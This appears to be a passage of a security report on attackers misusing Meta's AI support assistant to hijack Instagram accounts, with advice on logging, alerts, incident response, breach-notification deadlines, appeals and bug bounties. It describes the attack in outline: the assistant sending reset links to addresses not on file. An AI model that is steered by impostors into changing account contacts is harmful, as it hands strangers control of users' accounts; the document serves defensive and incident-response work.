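Insurance could strengthen or weaken the incentive to launch early. An insurer that charged more for an untested recovery tool would give the company a reason to test it. But if the premium stayed the same whatever the company did, the company would no longer have to consider even the $2.5 million expected loss when deciding whether to launch. Under an ordinary policy, the company also wouldn't have to pay for its users' losses unless those users had a valid claim against it.

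Some pressure falls on individuals. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security vendor Trellix, which found that security chiefs worry about their own liability. This worry may make them more careful, or it may only make them try to avoid blame. Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be flawed from well-known suppliers, because nobody gets fired for it.

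Customers can also leave after an account takeover. The retailer has more reason than Meta to worry about this, because a shopper who loses an account can buy from another shop the same day, whereas leaving Instagram means giving up followers.

### What is known about Meta's motives

Meta said it introduced the assistant to give people faster help at any hour, after years of complaints about its support. Reuters also describes the rollout as a response to the lack of human help for locked-out users. Companies are unlikely to announce every motive, but the complaints were real.

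Meta also needs to pay for AI. Capital Brief reports that Meta announced about 8,000 job cuts for May 2026 to offset its AI spending, which it expected to reach $125 billion to $145 billion in capital investment that year. Isaac and Tan report that Mark Zuckerberg considers a rapid shift to an "AI-first" organisation essential to Meta's future.

Brian Westnedge of Red Sift told Reuters that the incident landed "squarely in the middle" of Meta's poor human support, its layoffs and its AI spending. His comment doesn't show that any of the three led Meta to skip a test, so their link to the faulty recovery tool is an inference. The May layoffs can't have left the tool short of staff when it was built, because Meta began offering it to locked-out users in March. The layoffs and the tool may still have come from the same plan to cut costs.

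*Meta Platforms Sued Over ‘Repeated Failure’ to Protect Facebook Accounts* quotes a claim by Isgur's lawyers that Meta "decimated" its support staff through layoffs in 2022 and 2023 to improve its profits. If true, this would help explain why so many users needed an automated way back into their accounts, but not why the tool accepted a stranger's email address.

Meta decided to leave its other AI products running. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) suggested, based on this decision, that Meta "seems to view these failures as problems to fix along the way". The decision is consistent with that view, but Meta may instead have believed that the fault was confined to one tool.

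## Monitoring the assistant and responding to a takeover

If an attacker gets past the checks, the number of accounts lost depends largely on how soon someone notices. Instagram had 20,225 victims over 45 days, an average of about 450 a day. At that rate, stopping the fraudulent resets after three days would have left about 1,350 victims, and probably fewer, since the method spread widely only at the end.

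### What to record

The retailer's back-end program should log every action the assistant requests, including the ones it refuses. If the address check failed as it did at Instagram, the entry might look like this:

```
time:       31 May, 03:12
requester:  visitor in chat 88213, not logged in
account:    4182
proofs:     none
tool call:  send reset link to an address not on file
authority:  assistant's token for locked-out visitors
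result:     link sent
```

The log entry for a change of contact email also needs the old address so that it can be restored. The back-end program, rather than the model, has to write the log, because a model fooled by an impostor would record that it had verified the customer. The log should leave out the reset link and the token, because anyone who read the log could use them.

Software that searches for break-ins typically looks for unfamiliar programs, malware or logins from odd places. It finds little when someone misuses an assistant, because the assistant is a known program running on the company's own servers with a valid token. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) points out that Meta's bot apparently had permission to make account changes. The entry above is suspicious because a reset went to an unlisted address without any proof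 of identity. A search can find this only if the log records whether the address was listed and whether the requester proved their identity.

Companies also have to keep logs for longer than an attack can go unnoticed. If Meta had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have had no record of the first two weeks of the takeovers by the time it discovered them.

### Alerts that people can act on

Suppose a platform handles a million recovery chats a day, of which 450 are fraudulent. An alert catches 90% of the fraudulent chats and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. If $f$ is the fraudulent share of chats, $c$ the catch rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, then

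$$\text{share of alerts that are real} = \frac{cf}{cf + a(1-f)}$$

which here is about 4%. The alert sounds accurate, but there are over 2,000 honest chats for every fraudulent one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

A narrower rule could flag a chat only if someone adds a new email address, a reset follows immediately and nobody confirms the change from the old contact. Honest customers rarely meet all three conditions, so suppose the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% and the catch rate stays the same.

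| | Broad alert | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 405 | 405 |
| Frauds missed | 45 | 45 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4% | 80% |
| Reviewers needed, at 15 minutes per alert | 325 | 16 |

A narrower rule would probably catch fewer frauds, since an attacker who knows about it can wait a day before requesting the reset. But even if it caught only half of them, 69% of its alerts would be real. The company would also have to run the rule on about 30,000 honest chats without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.01%.

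The retailer can manage with the broad alert, even though it is cruder. If thieves make 100 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly recovery requests, the alert would produce 90 real alarms and 99 false ones, or about six alarms a day.

Watching the total number of chats wouldn't help the large platform detect the frauds. If people start chats independently, a daily total that averages a million varies by about 1,000 by chance ($\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$), which is more than twice the number of frauds.

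The most useful alert may be for a reset link sent to an address that wasn't on file 72 hours earlier. The retailer's rules impose a 72-hour wait on contact changes, so this should never happen on an account older than that. A separate program can look for such links every few minutes by comparing the mail server's records with the address history. Even one would mean that a check had failed, and the program could switch off the reset tool without waiting for a person. The comparison would catch both the fault Meta described and an assistant that first added the attacker's address to the account.

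In *Tell HN*, parable (2026), a user of the forum Hacker News, suggested another query that Meta could use to find victims. It would list accounts that the AI support tool had "recovered" and whose usernames changed soon afterwards. The list would miss most victims, since attackers changed the usernames of only about 3,500 of the 20,000 breached accounts in Meta's internal documents. But the query could have worked well as an alarm, because that is still an average of 78 accounts a day.

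Too few public cases give both a start date and a discovery date to establish a typical detection time, and those cases differ widely. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens about 12 days after the thefts began. When the attackers reset an MGM employee's login, the employee noticed within minutes. The 45 days at Instagram may be an underestimate if the Telegram users who were discussing a flaw in March had already used it.

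### The first hours

Once the retailer confirms that strangers are getting reset links, the order of its response matters.

1. **Disable the one faulty tool.** Customers can still track orders, so managers have less reason to hesitate than if they had to shut down the whole assistant. Engineers should block the tool in the back-end program, then send it a request directly to confirm that it refuses.
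2. **Cancel outstanding reset links and sessions.** A session keeps a user logged in after the password check. On some systems it survives a password change, so an intruder may stay inside the account after the owner has set a new password.
3. **Revoke tokens.** These include the assistant's own token, if someone may have copied it, and any that the intruder created by connecting outside apps to a hijacked account.
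4. **Restore the old contact details.** Until this is done, security codes and warnings may go to the thief.
5. **Preserve the logs.** Someone should suspend automatic deletion as soon as the response begins, and then make a copy that the assistant and its engineers can't alter.
6. **Notify users and regulators.** Notices about a disputed account should go to the contacts that were on file before the attack.

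According to Android Authority, hackers in a Telegram channel claimed that Meta had got the first step wrong by removing only the "Get Support" button, so scripts could still reach the assistant behind it. Meta contradicted this in its letter, saying it had removed the faulty code from the live system. The reports of takeovers after the announced fix don't establish who is right, but a company that had tested the back end directly could answer such a claim with evidence.

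Restoring contact details is the hardest step, because real owners will have made some of the changes. Meta acknowledged that real owners may have accessed some of the accounts it counted. A customer who changed her email because she had lost access to her old inbox would be locked out again if the retailer reversed every change. The retailer could instead restore the old address where the log contains no valid proof of identity, and freeze the doubtful accounts until a person reviews them.

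Meta's letter describes a compulsory security check and instructions to reset passwords. It doesn't mention restoring email addresses or usernames, though Meta may have done so. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion described resetting a password several times and losing the account again each time, without receiving any alert. The comment is anecdotal, but it describes what can happen if victims try to recover their accounts before the attacker's way in is closed.

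### Deadlines for telling people

An account takeover can be a personal data breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since the intruder gains unauthorised access to personal data. Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, and to give reasons if it takes longer. The company doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, but it must still document the breach. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that the company must also inform the people affected if the risk to them is high.

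The 72 hours start when the company is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, according to *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection regulators. An unconfirmed forum post might not start the 72 hours, but an engineer reproducing the attack and finding victims in the log probably would. The company can't delay notification until it has counted every victim. Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines on examples regarding personal* quotes the regulators' view that a full risk assessment "can happen in parallel to notification", with further details to follow.

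US states have their own notification laws. Meta filed a notice in Maine, where the state legislature's *Notice of Risk to Personal Data* (2025) requires a company to notify affected residents within 30 days of becoming aware of a breach and identifying its scope. A slow investigation can therefore postpone the deadline, although the law also forbids unreasonable delay.

| | EU (GDPR) | Maine |
|---|---|---|
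| When the clock starts | When the company is reasonably certain of a breach | When the company knows of the breach and has identified its scope |
| Regulator | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Must be told, but the law sets no number of days |
| Affected people | Without undue delay, if the risk is high | Within 30 days, if misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible |
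| A supplier that holds the data | Must tell the company without undue delay | Must tell the company immediately |

Meta told the states on 5 June, five days after it discovered the flaw. If the breach affected people in the EU, Meta would normally have had to notify the regulator there by 3 June.

Maine's law may not cover every takeover. Its definition of personal information includes account passwords and "other access codes", but not private messages, purchases or dates of birth. A reset code is arguably an access code, and Meta did notify the state, but the field for the information acquired is blank in the entry on the Maine Attorney General's site. The penalty for missing the deadline is modest, at up to $500 per violation and $2,500 a day, though other laws may add to it.

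The European Commission has proposed extending the EU deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limiting notices to higher-risk breaches, according to a European Parliament briefing. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament isn't expected to settle its own until February 2027. Talks can begin only after that, so companies still have to plan for 72 hours.

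### An appeal the assistant can't alter

Victims of the Instagram takeovers told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. LMG Security's *The Meta AI Hack* (2026) recommends setting up a recovery route that the assistant has no permission to modify before automating any work on account security. LMG, a security consultancy, sells related advice, but its reasoning is sound. If the assistant can change the contact details that an appeal relies on, a thief who misuses it can take over the appeal too. If it can close complaints, the thief can ask it to close the victim's complaint.

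The retailer should therefore prevent the assistant from changing the contact-detail history, the appeals queue or a freeze on an account. A locked-out customer also needs to be able to find out how to appeal without logging in or using the chat.

parable's experience shows how a limit on resets can lock out the owner. The attackers triggered about 100 reset emails, after which Instagram wouldn't send parable any more. parable got back in through a separate process for hacked accounts. The retailer allows three resets per account per day, so a thief could use up all three before breakfast. The appeal route needs a limit of its own.

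Having a person review the claim doesn't make the route safe, as Mat Honan's case showed. The reviewer should rely only on proof that predates the disputed change, such as the old email address or a saved recovery code, because the thief could have added anything newer. For accounts worth a lot of money, a second reviewer could confirm the decision, which would also make bribery harder.

Staffing is a problem in a large attack. If all 20,225 Instagram victims had needed a 15-minute review, 30 reviewers would have taken about 21 working days to finish. An automated check like Meta's can return most accounts faster if it uses contact details from before the attack. Reviewers can then handle the people who can't pass it. Jane Manchun Wong recovered her account in minutes, but a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security said that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges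 with an automated ticketing system.

### Reports from outsiders

Private reports worked fairly well for other assistants. ServiceNow repaired its flaw within a week of Costello's report, and Perplexity acknowledged Brave's within two days. Both reports came from researchers at technology companies, who would know how to contact a software maker. By contrast, parable posted the Instagram flaw publicly "for any Meta employees who may be reading", while it was apparently still unpatched. The post urged Meta to disable the feature, but it also gave the method to everyone else who read the forum. It doesn't mention whether anyone had tried Meta's own reporting channel.

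The retailer should publish an address for security reports and have someone on call who can switch off a tool without asking the product team. The support desk should forward complaints of stolen accounts to that person, and ordinary code should forward complaints made in the chat. The person on call can then try the reported method on a test account, which takes a few minutes for a flaw as simple as Instagram's.

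Switching the tool off for a false alarm would do little harm. At 400 resets a day, an hour's shutdown would send about 17 customers to the "forgot password" page instead. If the person on call can't tell within minutes whether a report is true, it makes sense to switch the tool off first and investigate afterwards. The retailer can test the arrangement by sending itself a report at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long the tool stays on.

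A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, can bring in reports that would otherwise go to forums or criminals. A bounty for an assistant should cover any method that gives a stranger control of an account, whether the fault is in the model or in the code behind it. A programme that excluded chatbot manipulation could discourage someone from reporting the Instagram attack, which looked like chatbot manipulation from the outside even though Meta traced it to ordinary code. The rules should also let researchers attack test accounts or their own accounts, and the company should promise not to sue those who stay within these limits.

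Bounties can't always match what a thief could earn, but they can still be useful. The Instagram hackers claimed to have taken usernames worth more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security. But someone like parable, who wanted the flaw fixed and posted it without being paid, mainly needed a quick way to reach a person who could turn the tool off.
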